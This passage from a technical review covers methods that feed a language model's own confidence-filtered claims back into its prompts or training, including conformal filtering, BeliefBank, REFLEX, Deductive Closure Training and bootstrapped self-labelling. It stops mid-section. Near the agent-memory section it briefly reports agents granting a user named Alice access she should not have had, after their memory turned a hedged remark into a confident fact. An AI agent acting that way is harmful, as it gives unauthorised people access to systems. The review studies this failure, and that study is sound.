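The method removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than deleting some biographies entirely and leaving others intact. The biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to his dates of birth and death, nationality, region and occupation.

### Keeping more claims

The share of claims kept can be far lower than this. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on answers to medical questions. All three reached the target for fully correct answers but kept very different shares of the claims.

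| Target | One threshold for all questions | Threshold that varies with the question | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The single threshold does badly because r_i depends on one claim. If more than a tenth of the labelled answers contain a false claim with a very high score, a 90% target pushes the threshold above nearly all other scores. MACI, Noh and colleagues' method, takes the claims in descending order of confidence and adds them while the product of their confidences stays above a cutoff. In the slow-worm example the running product is 0.97, then 0.85, then 0.70, so a cutoff of 0.8 would keep two claims. MACI sets the cutoff from labelled answers, separately for each group of questions. Part of its advantage comes from better scores, which combine ratings from three large models that did not write the answers. A loop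 that relies on one model's ratings of its own claims would not have those scores.

A single threshold can also be too strict for one topic and too lax for another. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found that a shared threshold met its target on average but deleted too much from texts about inventions and too little from texts about landmarks. They use a small neural network to predict from the question how strict the filter has to be. This brought both topics closer to the target and kept the overall guarantee.

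For a claim bank, limiting the share of false claims may be a better goal than requiring every claim to be true, because a bank of 20 with one false claim fails the stricter test as completely as a bank with ten false claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected share of false claims among those kept. A stricter threshold can increase this share by deleting a true claim and leaving a false one, so the procedure starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the average false share, with a safety margin, would exceed the limit. The guarantee has some slack, which grows if replacing one labelled example moves the threshold a lot. On medical questions, the method stayed within its limit and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

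These results depend on labelled answers that closely match the new ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller models in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

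### Why the guarantee fails in a loop

A claim bank creates this kind of mismatch. Suppose the user sets q from answers that the model wrote with an empty bank. The first round matches those conditions, but from the second round on, the prompt contains kept claims, so the model generates different claims from the ones people labelled. If the bank is visible during scoring, even the same claim can get a different score. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that when all the assertions in a prompt gave the same wrong answer, a threshold set without such prompts kept the right answer 74% of the time instead of 90%. Mixed assertions did not have this effect.

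The error rates also add up over rounds. Even if each of five rounds had a valid 90% guarantee, the chance that all five were free of errors could be as low as 50%.

One possible fix is to have people label new claims in every round. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) does something similar in robot motion planning, where a robot's behaviour changes how others around it move. It recalibrates repeatedly on data gathered under the robot's latest behaviour.

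Another option is to reweight the old labels. If the bank makes an output twice as likely as before, its labelled example counts twice as much. This requires the output's probability with and without the bank, which a user can compute for an open-weight model. The weights become unreliable if the bank favours outputs that were previously very rare. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal guarantees can in principle cover any dependence between old and new data, but the general calculation is far too large to carry out.

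A simpler method works if every question has its own bank. The user fixes all the earlier thresholds in advance, runs the whole loop separately on each labelled question, and uses conformal prediction only to filter the final output. The loop can then be treated as part of generating the answer, so the questions remain exchangeable. The guarantee covers only the final answer, not the claims kept along the way. It fails again if questions share a bank, because the claims kept for one question then affect the answer to the next.

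### Number, relevance, order and wording

A prompt rarely needs every claim that passes the filter. Each extra claim may be wrong, and it helps less if the prompt already contains something similar. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes this pattern in training. When a small Gemma model learned from increasing amounts of its own filtered output, redundancy and checking errors began to dominate beyond a moderate amount. This suggests that stricter filtering and more varied questions help more than additional output.

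A program also needs some measure of how relevant each claim is to the question, as BeliefBank has, because ranking by confidence alone tends to favour obvious claims. The claim that slow-worms have no legs, for example, is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help to answer a question about their diet.

Order matters most when claims depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) builds on Rubin-Toles and colleagues' standard of coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the question, established facts and the claims before it. Deleting "A slow-worm is a lizard" would then also remove "It can therefore shed its tail", even if the second claim scored higher. When a step fails its check, Mo, Tan and Zhang's system generates a new one from the steps already verified, which is close to the loop described here. The evidence for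 this method is weak, because the system scored 50.1% on a physics test, against 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and it used rules of physics as an outside check.

The program can also include each claim's confidence in the prompt. Suppose a slow-worm can shed its tail with probability 0.9 if it is a lizard and 0.1 if it isn't, and the model is 80% sure that it is a lizard. The correct probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the prompt states the claim as a fact, the model may answer 0.9 instead. Writing "probably (0.8)" beside the claim could prevent this, but only if the score is accurate and the model weights it correctly.

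Rejected claims can be useful too. If a calibrated model gives a claim a probability of 0.05, its negation has a 95% chance of being true, so the filter could add the negation whenever p(c) ≤ 1 − τ. With a threshold of τ = 0.8, a claim at 0.35 is too uncertain for its negation to pass. "A slow-worm is not a snake" might help more than another fact about the animal's eyelids, but it also puts the word "snake" in the prompt, which may make snake-related answers more likely despite the "not".

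### Whether the filter sets the ceiling

Repeating the loop can improve the model only while the filter can distinguish better outputs from worse ones. The pseudonymous writer harsimony (2022) argues this in *Bootstrapping Language Models* for a model that learns from its own best short stories. Once the filter can't distinguish good stories from excellent ones, selection no longer pushes the model towards the excellent ones.

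For claims, one can work out what a single pass achieves. If the filter keeps a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, then

odds of truth after filtering = odds before × a / b

At a threshold of 0.9, BTProp's score table gives a ratio a / b of about two, meaning that true claims pass about twice as often as false ones. Filtering a set of claims that is half true would therefore leave a set that is about 67% true. A second check with the same ratio and independent mistakes would raise the share to 80%, and a third to 89%. But if the model makes the same mistakes each time, the same claims pass again and the share stays at 67%.

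The loop as a whole can exceed 67% accuracy. If the bank helps the model generate better claims, so that 80% of the new ones are true, the same filter raises that share to 89%. But no number of rounds can remove a false claim that always scores as high as the true ones. The limit on accuracy depends on how many such claims the model produces, and it can shift if the bank changes the scores.

Replying to harsimony, gwern objected that the filter may matter little and that the better question is where new information comes from. A Go program can improve by playing itself because each game produces a new result under the rules. A language model has no such source for the gender of French nouns, which it either learned in training or didn't. Self-training can still bring out an ability the model has but seldom uses, though gwern argues that this works only once. harsimony answered that in self-play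 the opponent acts as the filter. For factual claims, the two views suggest separate limits, one set by what the model has learned and the other by how well it can recognise what it has learned.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the second limit. Its *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of a model's answers after the model filters them, minus their accuracy before. The researchers sampled 128 answers per question and had the model check each one. A more capable checker widened the gap, as harsimony's argument predicts. When they repeatedly trained models on the filtered answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capability. Most models gained nothing on information-retrieval tasks, which are the closest to factual claims.

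A filter can still help somewhat with facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and later training on other subjects damaged production more than recognition. The gap usually closed with enough exposure. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices and basketball scores. A filter should therefore help most with facts that a model has partly learned. It helps little when the model already answers correctly, and it can't help when the model never learned the fact.

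In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. An outdated claim that enters the bank could therefore pass every later check.

Repetition can also make the checker worse. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), a small Llama model trained on its own mathematics answers became less accurate at checking them, and after eight passes through the data it was less accurate at checking than at solving. Repeated prompting without training can also reduce accuracy. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports results for Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. With GPT-3.5 and no outside check, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 53.7%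 after two iterations to 22.1% after four, while on another it rose from 67.3% to 69.8%. Self-Refine passes on whole drafts, so a loop that feeds back only filtered claims might avoid some of that damage if the filter can detect the errors.

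## Storing beliefs and feeding them back with later questions

In 2021, Kassner and colleagues tested whether a question-answering model would do better if given some of its own earlier answers. Their system, BeliefBank, does not change the model's weights. It saves every answer, checks the saved answers for contradictions, and puts three saved answers before each new question.

### How BeliefBank works

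A belief, the paper's term for a stored claim, consists of a sentence, a label and a weight. For example, ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) records that the model answered yes to "Is a poodle a dog?" with a confidence of 0.9. A sentence labelled false counts as a belief in its negation, so the bank can also supply claims such as "a swallow is not a fish".

When asked whether a swallow has gills, the model answered yes, but it answered no when the prompt began with the claim that swallows are not fish.

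The model may also have answered, wrongly, that a swallow is a fish. To catch such errors, BeliefBank has a *constraint solver*, which uses rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Each rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. Changing the label of a stored belief also has a penalty, based on the model's confidence in it. The solver finds the labels with the lowest total:

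cost = λ × (sum of the weights of changed beliefs) + (sum of the weights of broken rules)

The constant λ sets how much weight the model's answers get relative to the rules. The resulting optimization problem is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem, which standard programs can solve.

In a made-up example, suppose the bank holds "a swallow is a bird" at 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" at 0.6, with λ = 1. The rule that nothing is both a bird and a fish appears once in each direction, each with a penalty of 1.0.

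| Labels | Changed beliefs | Broken rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird and fish | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| bird, not fish | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| fish, not bird | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| neither | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver changes "a swallow is a fish" to false, and the corrected belief can then precede the question about gills in the prompt. When the bank holds more beliefs, which ones the solver changes depends on how they conflict. In one real case, the model had classified a pine as a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Changing "plant" to false would have conflicted with "tree" and several other beliefs, so the solver changed "vertebrate" instead.

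Kassner and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the three beliefs for the prompt. *On-topic* selection takes random beliefs about the same animal or plant. *Relevant* selection uses the rules to find the beliefs that would conflict most strongly with a yes or no answer. For the question "Is a poodle an animal?", "A poodle is a dog" and "A poodle is a mammal" are good candidates because answering no would contradict both.

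Neither method requires a belief to have high confidence. Every answer enters the bank, so the threshold τ defined earlier is 0. The solver weights beliefs by confidence, which makes some harder to overturn than others. BeliefBank therefore tests feeding beliefs back but not filtering them by confidence.

*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the paper, gives a simplified example of how the two mechanisms can complement each other. The model gets four of ten facts about swallows wrong. Asking again with other beliefs in the prompt fixes two of the errors, and the solver fixes a third.

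### Results on animals and plants

The final version used 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. The model was Macaw, a version of Google's T5-large trained on about 400,000 questions and answers. The researchers supplied the statements in ten batches and scored the whole bank after each one.

They used F1, which combines precision (the share of statements accepted as true that really are true) with recall (the share of true statements accepted):

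F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most of the statements were false, so a model that rejected everything would have had high accuracy. Macaw instead accepted too many false statements, including "A poodle is a bathroom." Its recall was about 98%, but its precision was only about 54%.

Consistency in the table below is the share of applicable rules that the bank obeys. All figures are percentages.

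| Set-up | F1 after batch 1 | F1 after batch 10 | Consistency after batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.2 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| On-topic beliefs in the prompt | 69.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant beliefs in the prompt | 69.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Constraint solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant beliefs and solver | 72.4 | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The on-topic result is the best estimate of what a model can gain from its own claims alone. F1 rose by 8.5 points without any rules, but consistency didn't improve.

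Every other improvement in the table relied on outside knowledge. The researchers took 2,612 rules from two databases, ConceptNet and WordNet, and checked the implications by hand. They also used labelled facts about seven entities to set the rules' weights. The solver had a further advantage because the researchers labelled only some of the test statements by hand and used the same rules to infer the other labels. Its 16.5-point gain might therefore have been smaller on independently labelled facts.

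Once the solver was running, putting beliefs in the prompt helped less. It added nearly four points after the third and fourth batches, but only 0.8 by the end.

The researchers also tried prompts with beliefs about other entities, so that a question about poodles might come with claims about pines. F1 ended at about 72, which they did not consider significantly different from the score of the model alone. The prompts therefore helped only when the beliefs were about the right subject.

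In the other comparison, the model first answered every question without help, then answered them all again with relevant beliefs chosen from all the other first-round answers. The model had more beliefs to draw on for each question than in the batch-by-batch version, but its F1 was only 74.5, compared with 79.5 for batch-by-batch. Kassner and colleagues attribute the difference to a positive feedback loop in the batch-by-batch version, where better answers enter the bank and improve the prompts for later questions. They did not report a third pass, which could have shown whether the re-asking version would reach the same score.

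### A poodle that is not a mammal

The same loop can carry mistakes forward. At one point the bank contained the false belief "A poodle is not a mammal". With that belief in the prompt, the model switched from saying that a poodle is a dog to saying that it isn't. Such errors make the results depend on the order of the questions, since an early mistake can affect more of the later answers. The published scores don't show how much they would vary with a different order.

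A high threshold might have kept the poodle belief out of the bank, but only if the model had low confidence in it. The paper doesn't report how confident the model was.

A small trial also suggests that early mistakes matter. After the first batch, a person corrected every false belief in the bank, six on average, and the system then continued with the solver. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points, not counting the corrected beliefs.

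The solver made mistakes of its own. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the bank also held beliefs such as "rats have tails" and "rats catch mice". Several weak rules linked these traits to cats, and together they outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

Current models seldom make basic errors such as confusing poodles with bathrooms, so they have less room to improve on simple facts. The size of BeliefBank's gains is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help them.

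### Self-Talk, the forerunner

Giving a model its own statements as context is a slightly older idea. In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) had models such as GPT-2 generate and answer their own questions about a problem. In one problem, the model must choose whether Brett or Ian found a job less quickly after graduating, given that one of them had done an internship. The model completes a question beginning "What is the purpose of", for instance with "the internship", and then generates several answers. The program adds each answer to the problem separately and picks the choice that the model rates most probable with any one of them.

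Self-Talk has no memory and does not prompt the model for confidence scores. It favours likely claims in a crude way, by sampling only from the most probable next words. The researchers chose this because they found that it kept the text closer to the model's training data.

Accuracy improved on four of six sets of commonsense questions. It rose from 63.4% to 69.5% on a set about everyday physical tasks but fell from 34.0% to 26.9% on CommonsenseQA. The researchers asked people to judge the statements that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The judges considered about 60% of them factually correct and only 40% helpful. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the added statements were true or that their content caused the improvement.

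### From supplied rules to generated ones

Several of the same researchers went on to build systems that relied less on rules written in advance. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, had a model with 11 billion parameters write premises that would prove a possible answer. The model then rated each premise, and also rated whether the answer followed from them. A proof's score is the product of these ratings:

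score(answer) = p(premise 1) × … × p(premise n) × p(the premises imply the answer)

In one example, the model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity but confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. With invented ratings of 0.97 and 0.98 for the premises and 0.95 for the inference, the proof scores 0.90. The system uses the proof if it scores higher than the model's direct rating of the answer, which might be 0.55.

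Entailer uses confident claims to support an answer, but it multiplies their scores and doesn't put the claims in a prompt. The proofs barely changed accuracy, which was 75.2% with or without them on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On 51 of the 500 questions, the direct answer was right but the proofs led to a wrong one. False premises caused a third of these errors. One such premise was that plants grow closer together to conserve water when there is less of it.

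TeachMe returned to BeliefBank's method of putting stored sentences in the prompt, but its memory held corrections from users. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) simulated a user who supplied a key fact whenever the system got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new OpenBookQA questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The same model scored 75.2% when it answered directly, without proofs or memory, so TeachMe improved on direct answering by only 1.8 points, even though the added facts were correct and came from outside the model.

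Retrieving true but irrelevant facts sometimes led to wrong answers. For example, TeachMe correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe in water, but changed its answer to penguins after retrieving a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. A filter based on confidence wouldn't catch this kind of error, because the retrieved statement was true.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that avoids BeliefBank's dependence on supplied rules by having the model write the rules that link its claims. The model starts from each possible answer, generates reasons for it and then reasons for those reasons, and rates everything it has written. This produces a network of more than 350 statements per question on average. A MaxSAT solver then removes the contradictions at the lowest total penalty, much as in BeliefBank.

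In one example, the model answered that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with higher confidence about spiders. It also answered that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. These answers supported the claim about giraffes, so the solver rejected the claim about spiders.

Across three sets of questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy hardly moved.

| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
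|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

This suggests that much of the solver's benefit in BeliefBank came from the supplied rules, although the two studies also used different models and questions. In about 30% of a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, it kept false claims because the model was too confident in them or had too little evidence against them. REFLEX starts a new network for each question, and the paper suggests keeping one across questions as future work.

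### Deductive Closure Training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, moved the checking into fine-tuning. Their method, DCT, can work without labels or outside text:

1. The model writes a set of claims, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes claims that the seed implies and claims that contradict it.
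3. The program obtains the probability that each claim is true and chooses the likeliest set of labels that is logically consistent.
4. The program fine-tunes the model on the results.

The program chooses the consistent set of labels whose probabilities have the highest product. Suppose the seed is "a swallow is a fish", with an invented probability of 0.6. The model adds the implication "a swallow lives underwater" at 0.1 and the contradiction "a swallow is a bird" at 0.9. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the seed is false, the other two claims can take either label, and the most probable labels give 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The program therefore labels the seed false, although the seed alone would have passed a threshold of 0.5.

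The researchers tested DCT with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known people, places and things. Prompting with a few examples gave 71.7% accuracy, and DCT without labels raised this to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%. Training only on seeds, selected by their probability, gave 80.0%. That version is closest to a simple confidence filter, and over three runs it was not significantly worse than the full method. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the task format, since fine-tuning on 20 labelled examples reached 77.2%.

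Another comparison included a method that left the model's weights unchanged. The program generated claims related to each test statement and chose the most likely consistent labels, which gave an accuracy of 77.7%. A version of DCT that trained the model on claims related to the test statements reached 85.5%. Reasoning over the model's own claims therefore improved accuracy even without training, and training on the results improved it further.

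Akyürek and colleagues also proved a condition under which a simplified version of DCT improves the answer to a question. Let p* be a lower bound on the chance that the seed is correct, and suppose that, in the worst case, a wrong seed always leads to a wrong answer. The chance of a correct answer after training is then at least

p* × P(correct answer | question, correct seed)

Seeding a prompt with stored beliefs improves accuracy only if the model's average chance of answering correctly with the seeds exceeds its original chance. Suppose the original chance was 0.40 and an incorrect seed always leads to a wrong answer. If seeds are right 80% of the time, a correct seed must raise the chance above 0.50 on average. If they are right only half the time, it must raise it above 0.80. The same arithmetic applies to a single claim in a prompt. A filter that makes claims more reliable therefore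 reduces how much a correct claim has to help.

### Agent memories with confidence scores

Since 2025, interest in stored beliefs has grown among developers of *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Agents often need a memory that lasts longer than one conversation, but what these memories hold is mostly different from BeliefBank's claims. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines "factual memory" as facts about past events, the user and the state of the environment, which an agent has to learn from outside the model. *Memory as Belief* (2026) describes a memory of reusable reasoning rules and has the model leave specific answers out of it where possible.

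*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) comes closer. It stores the agent's opinions separately from facts about the world and records each opinion's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the time it was formed. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) carries the model's probability estimate from one step to the next, along with evidence for and against and a list of open questions. The model also receives new search results at each step, so it is not working from its own claims alone.

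Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store competing explanations of what an agent has observed. If a web service times out, their system, BeliefMem, might record both "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests", each with a probability. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion, its probability p becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

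Evidence of strength 0.5 would raise a conclusion from 0.7 to 0.85. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the probability drops to 0.25. The formula treats each observation as independent evidence, so it would be unsafe to use on a model's repeated claims. A claim that started at 0.7 and came up three more times with strength 0.7 would reach the maximum, even though the model had no new evidence. The scores are also not calibrated, and BeliefMem raises any new conclusion scored below 0.7 to 0.7.

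BeliefMem shows the model these probabilities along with the conclusions. When the researchers removed this part of the system, the agent's success rate on a simulated household task fell from 59.9% to 51.8%, and F1 on questions about long conversations fell from 42.4 to 28.5. The drop in F1 probably overstates the value of showing probabilities, because Mem0, an existing system that stores single conclusions without probabilities, scored 35.2 on the same test.

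By contrast, *PreCoMem* (2026) uses confidence scores to decide which stored statements to retrieve but hides them from the model that writes the reply. *LAMB* (2026) points out that keeping alternatives visible also takes up space, because a text memory has to repeat shared evidence for each alternative. When space runs out, the agent may forget findings or settle on one explanation too early.

A memory can also drop a statement's uncertainty when recording it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes agents whose memory software recorded a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated fact. In one test, the false statement was that a user named Alice was an administrator. Agents that read it as a confident fact gave her access she should not have had.

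## Labelling statements in repeated rounds

BeliefBank puts a model's earlier answers into the prompt as facts. A prompt can also present them as worked examples, which are statements labelled "true" or "false", before giving the model a new statement to label. The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the new statement. A prompt might contain "A slow-worm is a snake: false" and "Copper conducts electricity: true" before a statement about the boiling point of ethanol. These examples contain no information about ethanol, so any benefit comes from showing the model what kind of judgment to make.

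Shrivastava and colleagues tried this on base models, which may not treat a statement as something to check. Their bootstrapped few-shot prompting works in three steps:

1. The model labels a random subset of the statements with no examples in the prompt.
2. The program picks eight of the labelled statements, four labelled true and four false, and puts them before each statement in a new subset. The model labels that subset.
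3. The program picks 128 of the new labels, again half true and half false, and puts them before each test statement.

To get a label, the program compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

s = ln P("True") − ln P("False")

The program labels a statement true if its score is positive. The score is P(True) expressed as log-odds, so its distance from zero also measures the model's confidence. The program never uses ground-truth labels or changes the model's weights.

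The even split stops the model from just repeating the more common label, but it suits only collections in which about half the statements are true. Suppose 90 of 100 statements are true and the model labels 80% of each kind correctly. It would label 18 true statements and 8 false ones as false, so about 69% of the examples labelled false would be wrong.

Shrivastava and colleagues used four roughly balanced datasets. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, here paired with proposed solutions for the model to judge. TruthfulQA has answers to questions about common misconceptions. Alpaca has pairs of replies to a user's request, and the model judges which is more helpful and harmless. The fourth has pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model judges which one the man wrote. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter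 version for everything else.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to what the model achieved with correct labels in its prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy did not improve much until the second round. More rounds, or more examples in the last prompt, added one or two points at most.

A larger study of the same loop is by Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. Their version has no confidence filter. In round t, the model gives statement or question x a new answer, conditioned on N randomly chosen questions with their answers from the previous round:

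y_t(x) ~ P( · | x, (x_1, y_(t−1)(x_1)), …, (x_N, y_(t−1)(x_N)) )

where "~" means that the program samples the answer from this distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model | No examples | Model's own answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Solving GSM8K problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
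| Solving GSM8K problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |

The 39-point gain on GSM8K probably came from examples that got the model to write out proper solutions to problems it could already solve. The examples can hardly have taught it new mathematics. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, is closer to the factual claims in a claim bank. On that test, using the model's own answers as examples added less than two points. Correct answers did no better, so examples from any source could help little on MMLU. Gadetsky and colleagues say more generally that their method can help only where correct examples would.

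### What random labels achieve

A prompt full of examples may help even if the labels are worthless. To measure this, Shrivastava and colleagues labelled the examples at random, half true and half false, and reported how much of the possible improvement remained:

share recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

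On GSM8K, the model judged about 51% of solutions correctly without examples, about 61% with four randomly labelled examples, and about 68% with 16 correctly labelled ones. The randomly labelled examples therefore gave 10 of the 17 points of improvement, or 59%. Across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, two randomly labelled examples gave between 53% and 93% of the improvement from a long prompt with correct labels. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a point of the best result.

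Examples probably help because they show a base model what the task is and which words to answer with, whether or not the labels are right. A gain over the model's unaided accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its self-made labels were accurate, and studies of self-prompting that lack a random-label comparison may attribute the gain to the wrong cause.

The blog posts were an exception. Random labels made the model less accurate than it was with no examples, but one round of bootstrapping matched the accuracy of correct labels. The model was already about 75% accurate without examples, so it may have already understood the task, in which case random labels could only mislead it.

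### What selection by confidence adds

In the *confident* variant, the program chooses the next round's examples by the model's confidence instead of at random. The model labels 512 statements, and the program keeps the 64 it most confidently labelled "true" and the 64 it most confidently labelled "false". The aim is for the model to label the easy statements first and then use them as a guide to the hard ones.

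After one round, this selection improved accuracy on TruthfulQA but made little difference on GSM8K or Alpaca. This is partly because the most confident quarter of the first labels was much more accurate than the average label on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on the other two datasets. After more rounds, the selection was not much better than random selection on any dataset in the main comparison.

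Accuracy also doesn't depend strongly on the labels. Replacing random labels, half of them wrong, with entirely correct ones raised accuracy on GSM8K by about seven points. If the relation is roughly linear, a filter that made the labels five percentage points more accurate would raise the final accuracy by only about 0.7 points. There is even less to gain in later rounds, because the previous round has already improved the labels.

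For this use, filtering by confidence matters less than having examples and repeating the labelling. The result doesn't carry over directly to a claim bank. A wrongly labelled statement about copper does little harm to a judgment about ethanol, whereas "A slow-worm is a snake" in a prompt about slow-worms bears directly on whether the animal can shed its tail. Keeping the top 128 labels also differs from using a threshold τ, because it keeps 128 labels even when all of them are doubtful.

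In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that filtering mattered far more. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 16 correct examples and had each model label many more, stating its confidence each time. They kept the tenth of these new examples with the highest stated confidence and added some of them to the prompt. Across 16 sets of classification, translation and reasoning tasks, adding the filtered examples gave better results than the original 16 alone in nearly every case. Adding unfiltered examples gave worse results than the original 16 alone in 20 of 32 settings.

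Several differences could explain the disagreement. The prompt already had 16 correct examples to show the task, so added examples would help only if they were accurate. Some of the tasks also had many categories, up to 150, and a wrong example can teach the wrong meaning of a category. The filter was also stricter. However, Gu and colleagues report each result at the number of examples that worked best, and a user without correct answers couldn't know that number in advance.

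On classification tasks, accuracy typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 self-labelled examples and then declined. With correct labels it kept rising past that point, so the decline came from accumulated errors, not the length of the prompt. A version that feeds new labels back in rounds, and keeps only the most confident when the prompt is full, raised accuracy on one collection of user requests from 73.5% to 78.5% but did not consistently improve translation. At least half the statements in each round had to be chosen for variety, because always picking statements similar to those already labelled produced a uniform and biased set of examples.

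### At most one true answer

The *consistent* variant of bootstrapping uses the fact that some labels exclude others. If two solutions to a mathematics problem give different final answers, at most one can be right. Suppose the model scores three solutions to one problem as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Solution | Final answer | Score s | Label on its own | Label after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
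| 1 | 24 | 1.2 | true | true |
| 2 | 30 | 0.8 | true | false |
| 3 | 24 | −0.3 | false | true |

The program labels the highest-scoring solution true, along with every other solution that reaches the same answer, and labels the rest false. If no solution scores above zero, it labels them all false. For Alpaca, the two conflicting statements are "the first reply is better" and "the second reply is better", and the program accepts whichever scores higher.

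This variant applies the rule between rounds to the statements that will become examples. It doesn't apply the rule to the test statements, because a user with a real question may have only one candidate answer. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap to correct labels. Its advantage over plain confidence selection is that it compares claims about the same question. The model above was confident that the answer was 30, and only the rival solution showed that the label had to change.

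The TruthfulQA results are less reliable because the rule used there reveals information about the correct labels. It requires two answers to the same question to receive the same label if and only if both are true or both are false, which a program can check only by consulting the correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Since the rule requires these four to share a label, a model that knows Rome is a capital can label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about its size.

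Shrivastava and colleagues took the rule from an earlier method to keep the results comparable. They point out the leak, which affects the published results of both methods.

### Internal coherence maximization

That earlier method is internal coherence maximization, or ICM, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced for labelling training data without human help. Bootstrapping was partly an attempt to find out which of its components mattered. ICM doesn't judge labels one at a time. It searches for a whole set of labels that fit together, in the sense that the model could guess each label from all the others. The score of a labelled set D is

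U(D) = α × Σ_i ln P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled statements) − I(D)

where y_i is the label of statement x_i, and I(D) counts contradictions. The weight α was 50 at first, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search became too slow.

Suppose the model would guess each of four statements' labels with probability 0.9. The log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42, which gives a score of −21. With a different set of labels, each guessed with probability 0.6, the score is −102. A pair of contradictory labels lowers the score by only 2 points, one for each order of the pair, so the penalty has little effect compared with the first term. This may be why maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, which the search has to repair separately.

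The search goes as follows:

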